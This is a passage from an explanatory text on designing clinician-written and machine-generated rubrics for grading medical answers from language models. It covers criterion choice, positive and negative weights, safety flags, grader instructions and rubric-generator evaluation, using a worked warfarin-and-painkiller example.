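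In the athlete's foot case, the physician also had the model split an 8-point criterion into two, with 5 points for the length of treatment and 3 for daily foot care. Revision works well for faults like this, which the physician can see in the rubric. A missing criterion is easier to overlook, as with Baichuan's lists of candidates, so a lack of objections from the physician in the last round doesn't prove that the rubric is complete.

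Each criterion in Gong and colleagues' rubrics is a question that a doctor should ask a simulated patient, such as whether chest pain spreads to the arm. Language models draft the criteria from the case and medical guidelines. Other models score the drafts, send weak ones back for revision and check that the criteria cover the warning signs in the guidelines. Three experts then vote independently on each remaining criterion and may suggest new wording. Criteria that fewer than two experts vote to keep are deleted, and any overlapping ones among the rest are merged.

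Votes are quick and leave a clear record, but a vote on a criterion can only keep or remove it. The experts' comments are about improving the criterion under review, and nobody votes on whether the whole list is complete. The automatic check for warning signs runs before the experts delete anything, so a deletion could reopen a gap that the check had closed.

The two-vote rule also works against specialist knowledge. Suppose two general practitioners and a specialist in blood disorders vote on the warfarin criteria, and only the specialist wants a criterion on how paracetamol affects the INR. The criterion would be dropped, even though the specialist is the person most likely to be right about it. Asking for a short written reason whenever the vote is two to one would be a simple safeguard.

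Zheng and colleagues used 30 criteria for every case, a number they chose after a pilot and discussion with medical experts. In the pilot, short lists missed core content, long ones spread the grading over minor details, and most cases needed between 28 and 32 criteria. Fixing the number also keeps their pass threshold of ten comparable from case to case.

The physicians write some criteria specifically for the case, while others cover concerns common to many cases, such as communication and safety. They can consult a bank of 73 general criteria, which is a reference rather than a checklist. Complex cases have a higher proportion of case-specific criteria than simple ones. About 42% of the full set of 75,000 criteria appear in only one case.

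Writing a case and its rubric took roughly 8 hours for an easy case and 16 for a hard one, and independent review took another 2 to 4. The researchers put the total cost at around 1.6 million yuan. That works out to a little over 40 yuan (about 6 dollars) per physician-hour, which seems low for hospital doctors, so the estimate of either the hours or the cost is probably rough. The depth of review also varied. A second physician looked at every case, but in the largest group, of about 1,800 cases, only 10% to 30% received a detailed audit.

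Thirty criteria are too many for a case as small as the warfarin question. The author would need to find about 25 more, mostly from the common criteria. Because all 30 carry equal weight and none is negative, an answer could recommend ibuprofen, miss every criterion specific to warfarin and still meet 20 of the others. Under the threshold formula, that answer would score about half marks, well above the best model's average on the real test.

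For short questions, it might be better to set a maximum number of criteria and let the number vary by case. The four procedures could also be combined. For the warfarin question, one physician could list the essential points before seeing a machine draft, and a second, instructed only to look for what is missing, could review the result.

### Why uniform rubrics fail

When the Baichuan team's language models first wrote rubrics, they repeated much the same criteria from case to case. For the warfarin question, a uniform rubric might give credit for sympathy, plain language, a direct reply, some self-care advice and a suggestion to see a doctor if the problem continues, without checking for anything specific to warfarin.

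One answer expresses sympathy, recommends rest and ice, says that ibuprofen and paracetamol are both good choices, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts. It meets all five criteria. A second answer bluntly tells the user not to take ibuprofen, naproxen or aspirin with warfarin. It recommends up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day and advises telling the warfarin clinic if the user needs it for more than a few days, because paracetamol can change the test result. It is direct and plain, so it meets two of the five criteria.

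The case-specific rubric reverses the ranking. The first answer meets none of the four positive criteria, since it gives no dose limit for paracetamol, and it meets the negative one. The second meets three of the four positive criteria and loses points only for omitting the warning signs.

Adding a sixth criterion to the uniform rubric, "the answer is medically accurate", might catch the mistake about ibuprofen, but only if the grader knew about the interaction and thought of it. The grader would then be supplying the medical judgement that the physician was supposed to put in the rubric. Even if the grader caught the mistake, the first answer would still meet five of the six criteria.

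Zheng and colleagues found evidence that general criteria are easier to satisfy. Averaged over 11 models, answers met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as communication and disclaimers, but only 38.8% of those about the case's clinical content. The gap ranged from 15.1 to 24.6 percentage points across the models. The researchers had removed cases on which models scored above 50%, so these figures describe fairly hard questions.

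The worst outcome, in which an answer reaches the threshold of ten criteria by meeting only general ones, was rare. It was possible in about half the cases, but only about 1% of the answers that reached ten did so without any case-specific content. The more realistic harm is dilution, where easy points narrow the gap between answers that deal with the patient's problem and answers that don't. In one case, involving a cancer patient with suspected lung inflammation caused by immunotherapy, every model left out the same specialist tests and treatment steps, but the models still met 27.6% of the criteria on average.

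#### A generic instrument in emergency care

Medicine had trouble with generic quality scores before language models arrived. The PDQI-9 is a questionnaire on which readers score a clinical note from 1 to 5 on each of nine qualities, including whether it is accurate, thorough, organised and succinct. In *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017) tested it on 220 notes from an emergency department in Melbourne. Physicians had written half of the notes alone and half with the help of a scribe, an assistant who types during the consultation. Two experienced staff members scored each note.

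The correlation between the two readers' total scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One reader gave a note 18 points out of 45, and the other gave it 41. The researchers also picked four notes as examples of good and poor quality and had all nine readers score them. The four notes' average scores did not differ significantly, so the instrument's scores didn't distinguish good notes from poor ones.

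Scores on the nine items were closely correlated, with an internal consistency of 0.93 out of 1. A reader who liked a note tended to mark it high on everything. This suggests the readers were recording an overall impression nine times, a habit that *ExecRubrics* associates with vague criteria. One reader gave every note a 4 for accuracy, saying it was impossible to judge without having been at the consultation.

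A general question is hard to answer consistently even with only two options. Walker and colleagues included two yes-or-no questions alongside their 1-to-5 scale. Readers agreed 88% of the time on whether they could look after the patient using the note alone, but over 90% of notes got a yes, so two readers answering at random at those rates would have agreed about 86% of the time. Readers agreed 55% of the time on whether the note had errors or omissions, compared with about 51% expected by chance. They would probably have agreed much more often on a specific question, such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to penicillin?"

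Some of the trouble came from how the study used the instrument. The readers had no training or agreed standard, and they spent two to four minutes on each note, whereas the instrument's developers took seven to ten in their own tests. Specialists scoring notes from their own fields with an adapted version have agreed much better, though their agreement was measured differently. The emergency department result therefore shows that a generic instrument can fail badly under ordinary conditions, but not that it always will.

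Measured agreement can also be low because nearly all the scores are alike, as with WHBench's equity criteria. *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* reports on a modified PDQI-9 applied to AI-written notes. Two groups of evaluators gave scores within one point of each other at least 96% of the time on every quality. But the intraclass correlation, which shows how consistently evaluators tell one note from another, was only −0.07 to 0.35. A hospital might be content with scores that close, but a developer would learn very little from them about which of two models to choose.

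Case-specific criteria don't guarantee that scores will differ enough to be useful either. *InclusionMed* ran eight models on HealthBench, whose rubrics are mostly case-specific, and dropped it from its index because the models' scores were too close together. It kept HealthBench Professional. A criterion distinguishes answers only if some meet it and others don't, and even specific criteria can become too easy as models improve.

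### What shared criteria are good for

When rubrics are purely case-specific, nobody can say how often a model fails to mention emergency care, because no two cases test for it in the same words. It is also difficult to check a grader on a criterion that appears only once. OpenAI could compare its grader with physicians on HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria because those criteria recur in many conversations.

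Shared criteria can also prevent oversights. Shah and colleagues argue against universal scoring criteria, yet they require two in every rubric, one on whether the note covers the whole consultation and one on whether it avoids repeating what the chart already contains. Both apply to any consultation, and a rubric writer absorbed in the clinical details could easily leave them out.

The bank of 73 criteria that Zheng and colleagues compiled can serve a similar purpose. One entry is about covering likely emergencies, with the example "if you are taking anticoagulants and experience bleeding". A physician who consulted the bank while writing the warfarin rubric would have been reminded of the warning signs. Other entries would not help, such as the one about whether the system has a mechanism for user feedback, which a grader can't tell from an answer.

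Shared criteria cause problems when authors apply them where they don't belong, as with WHBench's criterion on social conditions. Health-SCORE avoids some of this by selecting the relevant items from a general list for each question, as *ExecRubrics* describes. *EvidenceAgentBench* uses one template for all its cases and fills in the patients, treatment, results and certainty of each piece of research. Two criteria appear only in some cases. The one on reasons for lower certainty appears in the 34 cases where the research summary gives such a reason, and the one on harms or a second outcome appears in the 61 cases that report one. Every rubric therefore has 10 to 12 positive points, which keeps scores comparable across cases.

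A template still needs facts specific enough to grade. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their method with a 62-year-old man who has high blood pressure and wakes with chest pain and sweating. The guidelines call for an ECG, which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage. In the published summary, the matching criterion is to provide a "substantive clinical workup". A grader could decide that an answer naming neither test meets this criterion. Many of the team's other criteria name specific drugs, doses and test thresholds, so the full rubric may be more exact than the summary.

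For the warfarin question, the warning-signs criterion is the best one to share across cases. A team could use the same sentence for every patient on a blood thinner, changing only the examples, and then count how often each model omits the signs. The ibuprofen criterion should be applied only to cases where someone is looking for a painkiller.

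## Assigning positive and negative weights

Before the five criteria for the warfarin patient can produce a score, a clinician must decide how many points each one is worth. These weights are claims about relative clinical importance, so giving one criterion +10 and another +5 means claiming that the first matters twice as much. Because the points are added up, an answer can also make up for missing the +10 criterion by meeting two worth +5, and an error worth −10 exactly cancels the benefit of meeting a criterion worth +10. Few clinicians would describe their judgement in terms of these trade-offs, but adding up the points builds them into the score.

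### The scales in use

HealthBench weights run from −10 to +10, as Ravichandran and colleagues describe, and Baichuan's experts use whole numbers in the same range. Zhou and colleagues allow −20 to 20. A wider range only lets a rubric's author make the heaviest criterion count for more relative to the lightest. It isn't harsher in itself, because the formula divides by the total of the positive weights, so doubling every weight leaves the score unchanged.

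Some teams don't use negative weights. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) weight criteria from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. With only positive weights, an answer that recommends a dangerous drug can score the same as one that never mentions it, unless a criterion gives credit for leaving the drug out. Zheng and colleagues use 30 unweighted criteria per case.

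WHBench, the women's health test, adds points when an answer passes a criterion and deducts points when it fails. Maurya and colleagues give +6 to an answer free of unsafe advice and −5 to one that contains some, while a formatting criterion carries only +2 and −1. Because an answer must either pass or fail, +6 and −5 work exactly like a single weight of 11, and the deduction is not a special penalty for danger. Unsafe advice lowers the score by 11 points, slightly more than missing the core clinical conclusion (9) or not answering the question (8).

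*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist advice, has the largest gap between weights. It counts a severe error 24 times as heavily as a mild one.

| Rubrics | Weights | Heaviest to lightest | Reported guidance for choosing a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baichuan-M2* | Whole numbers from −10 to 10 | 10 to 1 | "Predefined scoring criteria", with topics as examples |
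| Zhou and colleagues | −20 to 20, never 0 | 20 to 1 in whole numbers | No rule; a language model proposes weights and physicians correct them |
| Ismail and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 5 to 1 | Labels for the two ends, and a check by a second clinician |
| Maurya and colleagues | Points for passing and for failing | 11 to 3 | Points fixed in advance for all questions, according to clinical severity |
| Zheng and colleagues | None | 1 to 1 | Not needed |
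| Wu and colleagues | Mild 1, moderate 8, severe 24 | 24 to 1 | A nine-point scale tied to definitions of harm |

### Choosing a number

A clinician assigning weights from −10 to 10 has to decide what separates a 6 from an 8. The predefined scoring criteria in *Baichuan-M2* include diagnostic accuracy, inquiry logic, suitable treatment, communication and empathy, and medical ethics. These topics remind an expert what to consider, but two experts who both consider empathy could still give it weights of 3 and 7.

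In the athlete's foot case from Zhou and colleagues, the physician asked for the 8-point criterion to be split. The published comment gave no point values, so the language model apparently chose 5 and 3. The physicians had to approve the result, and the numbers seem reasonable. Still, a reviewer concentrating on the medical content may accept a proposed weight just because it isn't obviously wrong.

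Wu and colleagues give their experts much more guidance. Their 100 cases come from written questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. The scale combines an established method for judging whether a treatment is appropriate with the World Health Organization's definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm. A 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that carrying it out could. Ratings of 8 and 2 indicate moderate harm, 7 and 3 mild harm, and 4 to 6 actions of uncertain value.

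This replaces "how important is it?" with a question about what would happen to the patient, which is probably easier to answer consistently. The three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. Wu and colleagues count a harm as severe only if all three physicians call it severe, and otherwise lower it by one class.

The points assigned to each class have less clinical basis than the classes themselves. Wu and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and chose 1, 8 and 24 because small changes around those values hardly altered the ranking of the models. This is a sensible way to get a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones. A rubric author could use the nine-point scale but would still need a clinical argument for the relative weights.

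### How a dangerous answer can win

Suppose the author of the warfarin rubric chooses the illustrative weights below, though another clinician could defend different ones. Answer X gives good advice on paracetamol, clotting tests and warning signs, but it also says that ibuprofen tablets are safe. Answer Y contains only a warning against anti-inflammatory tablets.

| Criterion | Weight | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
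| Warns against anti-inflammatory tablets | +10 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests paracetamol with a daily limit | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions the effect of paracetamol on clotting tests | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Names at least two warning signs | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Says that ibuprofen tablets are safe | −10 | Met | Not met |

The positive weights add up to 25. X earns 6 + 4 + 5 − 10 = 5 points and scores 5/25, or 0.20. Y earns 10 points and scores 0.40. Neither is a good answer, since Y never tells the user what to take. But Y should score higher, because a patient who follows X could end up in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

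That order depends on the weights. If each positive criterion is worth 1 point and the negative one is worth −1, X earns 3 − 1 = 2 of 4 points and scores 0.50, while Y earns 1 of 4 and scores 0.25. Equal weights imply that recommending ibuprofen is no worse than forgetting to mention a clotting test.

Carefully chosen weights can also fail when minor criteria are added. Suppose a colleague restores five that the author had left out, such as rest, ice and a word of sympathy, and gives each +5. X, the wordier answer, meets all five and Y meets none. The positive weights now total 50. X has 5 + 25 = 30 points and scores 0.60, while Y still has 10 points and scores 0.20.

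The penalty for calling ibuprofen safe is still −10, but X now outscores Y because its points from minor criteria offset the error. To put Y ahead again, the penalty would have to exceed 30 points, which is more than even the −20 to 20 scale permits. An author who sets a penalty therefore needs to know how many easy points the finished rubric will contain. Lowering the weights of minor criteria or cutting most of them would help, but as long as the score is a sum, enough small merits can outweigh any fixed penalty.

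### Separate safety flags

A safety flag avoids the problem by recording the most serious errors separately from the summed score. The results then show both that X scored 0.60 and that it gave dangerous advice, and points for sympathy or ice can't cancel the flag. Jiang and colleagues propose a flag of this kind for hazards that clinicians list in advance, and WHBench reports the share of answers with unsafe advice or a dangerous omission beside its scores. Wu and colleagues also report, separately from their main score, how often a model's advice could cause severe harm.

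*No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) shows how much a weighted total can hide. The researchers had five language models rate 2,849 medical answers from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, then took the median rating for each kind. They label an answer "Critical" if any of the seven medians reaches 0.4, and they also report a weighted total of all seven.

False or outdated clinical information has the largest weight in that total, 0.25. An answer that scored 0.4 for false information and 0 for everything else would have a total of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, which looks close to harmless, but the flag marks it as critical. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa say that their weights are an expert design and that no single empirical study supports them. They recommend a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers over several rounds, to check or replace the weights.

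The threshold for a flag can also be badly chosen. The instructions to the five models describe ratings up to 0.5 as acceptable, but an answer rated 0.45 still counts as critical. Grading mistakes also have a larger effect on a flag than on a sum, because one wrong verdict changes a summed score only a little but can cause a safe answer to be flagged as dangerous. It therefore seems wise to keep flags for a few plainly worded errors and to have a physician check the flagged answers.

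Flagging answers doesn't determine how to rank models either. One developer might reject any model whose severe-harm rate exceeds a set limit and compare scores among the rest. Another might give every flagged answer a score of zero. Both rules require an explicit clinical decision about how much harm is tolerable, whereas a single total score would leave that decision implicit in the weights.

### Giving credit for errors avoided

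In the usual formula, an answer gains nothing by avoiding an error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a different one, in which an answer earns the points of every negative criterion it avoids. The divisor is the sum of all the weights with their signs removed:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j m_j + \sum_{j:\,w_j<0} |w_j|\,(1-m_j)}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

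As before, $m_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. In the original warfarin rubric, the divisor is 10 + 6 + 4 + 5 + 10 = 35. X earns 15 points for its three positive criteria and none for the negative one, so it scores 15/35, or 0.43. Y earns 10 points for its warning and 10 for not calling ibuprofen safe, so it scores 20/35, or 0.57.

Both scores rise, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14. Y stays ahead because, for any one rubric, this formula adds a fixed number to the points an answer would earn under the usual formula and then divides by a fixed number, which can't reverse the order of two answers. An answer can therefore still make up for an error by earning points on other criteria. With the five minor criteria added, for example, X scores 0.67 and Y scores 0.33.

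The two formulas differ mainly at the bottom of the scale. Under the usual formula, an answer that says only that ibuprofen is safe would earn −10/25, or −0.40, which is then raised to zero, the same score as a blank answer. Under the alternative formula, the dangerous answer scores 0 and the blank one scores 10/35, or 0.29. This matters in training because a model typically learns from differences between the scores of several of its own answers to the same question. If they all score zero, it can't learn which was worst. Zhou and colleagues, who use the usual formula, report a large spike of zero scores among the weaker models.

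The drawback is that a blank answer would score 0.29 on the warfarin case but 0 on a case without negative criteria, such as some of those in Zhou and colleagues' test. Averages over a mixture of cases would therefore partly reflect how many errors the rubric writers happened to list. Each error also lowers the score by less. Calling ibuprofen safe takes off 0.29 instead of 0.40.

It is still unclear how the alternative formula performs in practice. The training rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues used had only positive weights, and the two formulas give identical scores in that case.

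### Where models lose the heavy points

Weights matter most when models do well on low-weight criteria and badly on high-weight ones. Ismail and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using five difficult scenarios and 184 criteria written by practising clinicians. Clinicians decided whether each answer met each criterion. The models met 80% to 90% of the criteria with a weight of 1, but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those with a weight of 5. Of the 108 critical criteria, 55 were not met by any model.

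One of the 55 concerned a woman expecting twins who had severe asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Labetalol is a standard drug for the blood pressure, but it can tighten the airways. The criterion required the answer to treat asthma as a relative contraindication, a reason to weigh the risk against the benefit. All three models ruled the drug out. They lost 5 points, the same as if they had not mentioned labetalol, although ruling it out at least shows awareness of the danger.

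Ismail and colleagues describe the overall result as an inversion of clinical priority, but their counts support a weaker claim. Pooled over the three models, answers met 36% of the criteria with a weight of 3, 33% of those with a weight of 4 and 35% of those with a weight of 5. The clear divide is between trivial criteria and the rest, and only ten criteria had a weight of 1. The obstetric scenario also accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. Without that scenario, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31%. The team also kept only scenarios on which the models averaged below 0.60, which partly explains the low figures.

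When most criteria get the top weight, a weighted rubric works much like an unweighted one. Ismail and colleagues' clinicians gave the top weight to 108 of 184 criteria, nearly 60%. Claude met 45% of the criteria and earned 43% of the available points, so the weights changed its overall result by only about two percentage points.

#### Errors that models add

That study used only positive weights, so it provides little evidence about harmful additions. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models on rubrics with negative criteria, and Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored below the doctors' original replies because of those criteria. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the doctors outperform the best models by avoiding unsafe behaviour.

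That conclusion may be right, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. The comparison counts criteria without their weights, so it doesn't show whether the additional errors were serious. The negative criteria also cover contradictions and invented facts, some of which may be harmless. The consultation platform limits the length of each reply, and the rubrics include that limit. If it is a negative criterion, some of the models' penalties are for replies that were too long.

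On a sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.7% and the doctors' original replies scored 50.3%. Physicians who had plenty of time and could look things up scored 60.1% on the same cases, so the doctors' ordinary replies are a modest target.

#### Errors that models make by leaving things out

One of the cases from Wu and colleagues contains a clear example of a dangerous recommendation. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wanted to continue treatment. One model advised giving the next dose more slowly, after preventive medicines. A better answer recommended cancelling the dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist.

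Yet omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found when they tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Depending on the system, following the advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. They calculated that doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases. These results are a strong reason to be cautious about any formula that gives an answer points for saying nothing.

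The figure for omissions is probably somewhat high, because the automatic grader often treated an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions also concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not have treated as part of the question. Even so, it seems fairly clear that an author has to use heavy positive weights to guard against dangerous omissions, since negative criteria mostly catch bad advice. In the warfarin rubric, missing the +10 warning and meeting the −10 criterion each lower the score by 0.40. If the author had given the warning only +3, leaving out the main danger would have lowered the score much less.

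Omission is also hard to grade. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored harm from action and harm from omission separately on 60 clinical scenarios. One language model graded 551 answers as harmful by omission, and another graded 477 of those (86.6%) as having no such harm. On a sample of 100 answers, the more lenient model's scores agreed with physicians' scores about as well as the physicians' scores agreed with one another, so the stricter model may have overcounted. Either way, asking whether an answer caused harm by leaving something out is too open a question to give stable results. A criterion that names the missing action leaves the grader much less to decide.

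### Getting graders to read negative criteria correctly

A negative weight works only if the grader treats "met" as meaning that the answer contains the fault described. Baichuan's team found that language models often get this wrong. Suppose the criterion "Says that ibuprofen tablets are safe" has a weight of −10, and an answer properly warns the patient about ibuprofen. The grader may judge whether the answer handles ibuprofen well and mark the criterion "met". The program then deducts 10 points from the answer for a claim it didn't make.

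Reversing that one verdict for both answers lowers Y from 0.40 to 0 and raises X from 0.20 to 0.60. A reversed verdict distorts the score more when the penalty is heavier, so the error is largest on the criteria that matter most for safety.

*Baichuan-M2* addresses this with separate grading instructions for positive and negative criteria. The instructions for a positive criterion state that it describes an acceptable response, and the grader enters true or false in a field named "acceptable". The instructions for a negative criterion state that it describes an unacceptable response, and the field is named "unacceptable". A bad answer that matches a negative criterion is therefore marked "unacceptable: true", so the grader no longer has to work out whether "true" means good or bad. *Baichuan-M2* reports that grading became more reliable and accurate, but doesn't give the size of the improvement.

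Zhou and colleagues give the grader the same instructions for positive and negative criteria, with a warning that a criterion may describe undesirable behaviour. In that case, "true" means the answer showed the behaviour, and the grader should judge only whether it did. They compared the grader's verdicts with those of physicians on 200 cases, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.920 on negative criteria and 0.768 on positive ones. The warning may well be enough for a grader to handle negative criteria correctly, although the comparison didn't include instructions without it. Negative criteria can also be easier to agree on because most answers plainly don't contain the error.

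Rubric authors can help by wording negative criteria to describe what an answer says rather than what it omits. A grader can find text that matches "Says that ibuprofen tablets are safe", but "Fails to warn about ibuprofen" requires the grader to answer "true" because something is absent and remember that "true" is bad. Neither remedy helps when the author has given a criterion the wrong sign, as happens in some published rubrics. Under the Baichuan arrangement, the wrong sign would also select the wrong instructions.

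### Testing weights against an expert panel

If a weight is a claim about importance, other experts can check it. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow a method from educational testing. Each member of a panel marks every criterion as essential or not, without regard to its weight. The votes for a criterion become a number between −1 and 1:

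$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

CVR stands for content validity ratio, $N$ is the size of the panel and $n$ is the number of members who voted "essential". With five members, five votes give 1, three votes give 0.2 and no votes give −1. A criterion with a positive CVR, and so with majority support, belongs to the core of the rubric. Aich and colleagues then calculate three measures, ignoring the signs of the weights:

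- **Rank correlation** compares the order of the weights with the order of the CVRs. It is 1 if the two orders match and negative if the heavier criteria tend to be the ones the panel considers less essential.
- **Core weight share** is the fraction of the total weight that sits on core criteria.
- **Failure score retention** is the score that an answer keeps after failing one core criterion and doing everything else right. The measure uses the core criterion with the smallest weight, where failure is cheapest. A high value is a bad sign.

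Suppose that five physicians vote on the warfarin rubric. All five call the warning and the negative criterion essential, four say so of paracetamol, three of the warning signs and one of the clotting test. The weights follow the same order as the votes, so the rank correlation is 1. Every criterion except the clotting test is core, which gives a core weight share of 31/35, or 0.89. The lightest core criterion has 5 of the 35 points, so an answer that fails only that one keeps 30/35, or 0.86. (That figure assumes credit for avoided errors. Under the usual formula the answer would keep 20/25, or 0.80.)

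Adding the five minor criteria at +5 each, with no votes for any, lowers the rank correlation to about 0.69, which many people would still consider respectable. The core weight share falls much further, to 31/60, or 0.52. Nearly half the points now go to things the panel considers inessential, and this change let X win. Failure score retention rises to 0.92. A long rubric scores high on this measure whatever its weights, because each criterion is a small part of the total, so the measure is best used to compare rubrics of similar length.

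Aich and colleagues applied the measures to 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and computing tasks. They could calculate a rank correlation for 48 of them, and the average was 0.195. The correlation was negative for 10 rubrics, though some of those results may be noise, since five votes per criterion give a coarse ranking. The low average still suggests that experts often set weights without much regard for what is essential.

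They also took 35 rubrics and moved weight from core criteria to other criteria in three steps. The rank correlation dropped from 0.19 to −0.52 at the first step and then barely changed, while the core weight share kept falling, from 0.72 to 0.47, 0.25 and 0.08. A team checking its own rubrics can therefore use the correlation to detect that the order is wrong, and the core weight share to judge how much of the score is affected.

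These results may not apply to medicine, because a language model played all five experts on the panel and the tasks were not conversations with patients. The measures also ignore what makes medical weights difficult. They remove the signs, so a −10 for dangerous advice counts the same as a +10 for good advice, and Aich and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study penalties or rules that override the sum. A medical team could replace the simulated panel with physicians with little extra work, since marking criteria as essential takes far less time than writing them. The team would still have to decide separately which errors are too serious for any number of points to offset.

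## Expanding expert rubrics with language models

Training a medical model can take more rubrics than clinicians have time to write. In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small medical model on up to 28,000 consultations, each with its own rubric. At one hour per rubric, one physician would need about fourteen years of full-time work to write that many. Developers therefore have clinicians write or correct a limited set of seed rubrics and use a language model to write the rest.

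The model receives a new case and instructions, and returns criteria with positive or negative weights. Teams differ in whether and how they use seed rubrics. Baichuan's team trained a model on them beforehand. Wang and colleagues look up seed cases that resemble the new one and put them in the prompt. Other teams use no seed rubrics and have the model derive criteria from medical literature or a physician's answer. There is fairly good evidence that these methods produce sensible-looking criteria, but much less evidence that they produce the ones that matter most.

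### Training a model to write rubrics

In the last step of Baichuan's five-step procedure, language models imitated expert examples. According to *Baichuan-M2*, larger models write better rubrics but cost too much to run during training, which requires new rubrics in real time for conversations with simulated patients. The team therefore trained a smaller model, the rubrics generator, only to write rubrics.

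They first collected prompts from patient records, from reference works such as guidelines and textbooks, and from artificial tasks such as writing an inpatient note. After removing duplicates and easy prompts, they paired the rest with rubrics. They mixed these pairs with mathematics, programming and instruction-following examples, which they expected to make the generator more logical. They trained the generator with both supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards better output.

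The team tested the generator on 100 cases spread evenly across categories. The seed procedure produced candidate criteria for each case, and medical experts selected the most appropriate ones. The generator then wrote criteria for the same cases. GPT-4.1 compared the two sets and rated them consistent 92.7% of the time.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the team counted two criteria as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension, which it took as a sign that they had the same intent. In the warfarin case, "warns against anti-inflammatory tablets" and "recommends rest and ice" could both fall under suitable treatment. An expert's rubric with the first and a generated rubric with only the second would match, although only the first addresses the patient's risk of a serious bleed.

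How lenient this was depends on how narrow the dimensions were. If they were as broad as "treatment" and "communication", almost any two competent rubrics would match, even for different patients. Comparing the experts' rubric for one patient with the generator's rubric for another would show how lenient it was. If unrelated cases agreed 85% of the time, 92.7% agreement would be weak evidence that the generator can match the experts' rubric for a particular patient.

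The test was also poorly suited to finding missing points. The experts chose from machine-written candidates, so the generator's score would not drop if it left out a point that the candidates had also missed. The generator was trained on rubrics produced by much the same procedure, which makes shared omissions more likely. The matching ignored weights, so a criterion worth +2 could match one worth +10, and it was done by GPT-4.1 rather than a physician.

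The result suggests that the generator usually covers the same broad areas as the experts. *Baichuan-M2* also presents the test as evidence that the generator balances variety, cost and coverage of core points, but comparing dimensions can't show whether the generated rubrics include the core points.

### Showing the model similar cases

Wang and colleagues don't train a rubric writer. Their seeds are about 4,000 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' rubrics, leaving out HealthBench Hard, which they keep for testing. For each new consultation, their system works as follows:

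1. A program turns the consultation into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It finds the ten closest seed conversations and keeps the top three with their full rubrics.
2. The program also searches the individual criteria from all the seed rubrics. It takes the 50 closest, and a second model ranks them by relevance and keeps 15.
3. A prompt combines the new consultation, the three cases, the 15 criteria and some examples of bad criteria, such as "Doctor was helpful."
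4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, writes new criteria with weights from −10 to 10. On the main set of 2,082 consultations, it wrote about twelve per case.

The prompt instructs the model to draw principles from the examples rather than copy them. It also defines bands of weights, with −8 to −10 for errors that could threaten life and −4 to −7 for failures that could lead to a poor outcome. The top positive band is less clear because it covers both potentially life-saving actions and exceptionally skilful handling of a complex case, so a model could reasonably give tactful communication as many points as sending someone to hospital.

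Another rule bans negative criteria that begin "Fails to" or "Does not". An answer with a dangerous omission therefore loses only the points it would have earned from positive criteria, and here a language model sets those points.

#### What the examples improve

Retrieval made the criteria more varied. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 write about 2,400 criteria for 200 cases with the retrieved examples and about as many without them. With the examples, 0.08% of the criteria (about 2) had a near-copy in another case's rubric, compared with 1.29% (about 31) without them. The repeated criteria included "Uses clear and concise language", which would fit any patient. The check for near-copies compared words, so it would miss criteria that make the same general point in different terms, and both figures are probably too low.

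The examples also helped in training. A small model that scored 7.22 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard rose to 17.89 after training with the retrieval-based rubrics, but only to 10.69 with the others. This result is useful because it measures the rubrics' effect on a model, not just how they look. However, the seeds and the final test both come from HealthBench, so the gain shows that the new criteria resemble what HealthBench's physicians look for. If those physicians tended to overlook a point, it could be missing from the seeds, the new rubrics and the test without lowering any score.

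Which model wrote the rubrics mattered about as much as the examples. With the same prompts, the trained model scored 20.2 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the rubrics and 12.3 when GPT-5-Chat wrote them. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-Chat's criteria were more generic and less explicit about what could go wrong.

A physician also reviewed 686 of the criteria, from 60 cases that the researchers picked because automatic graders disagreed about them, and considered 90.7% clinically meaningful. That is reassuring for such difficult cases, although a clinician would presumably want to change or remove the rest, about one criterion in eleven. The physician rated only the criteria already on the list, so the figure does not show whether any were missing.

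#### Inherited blind spots

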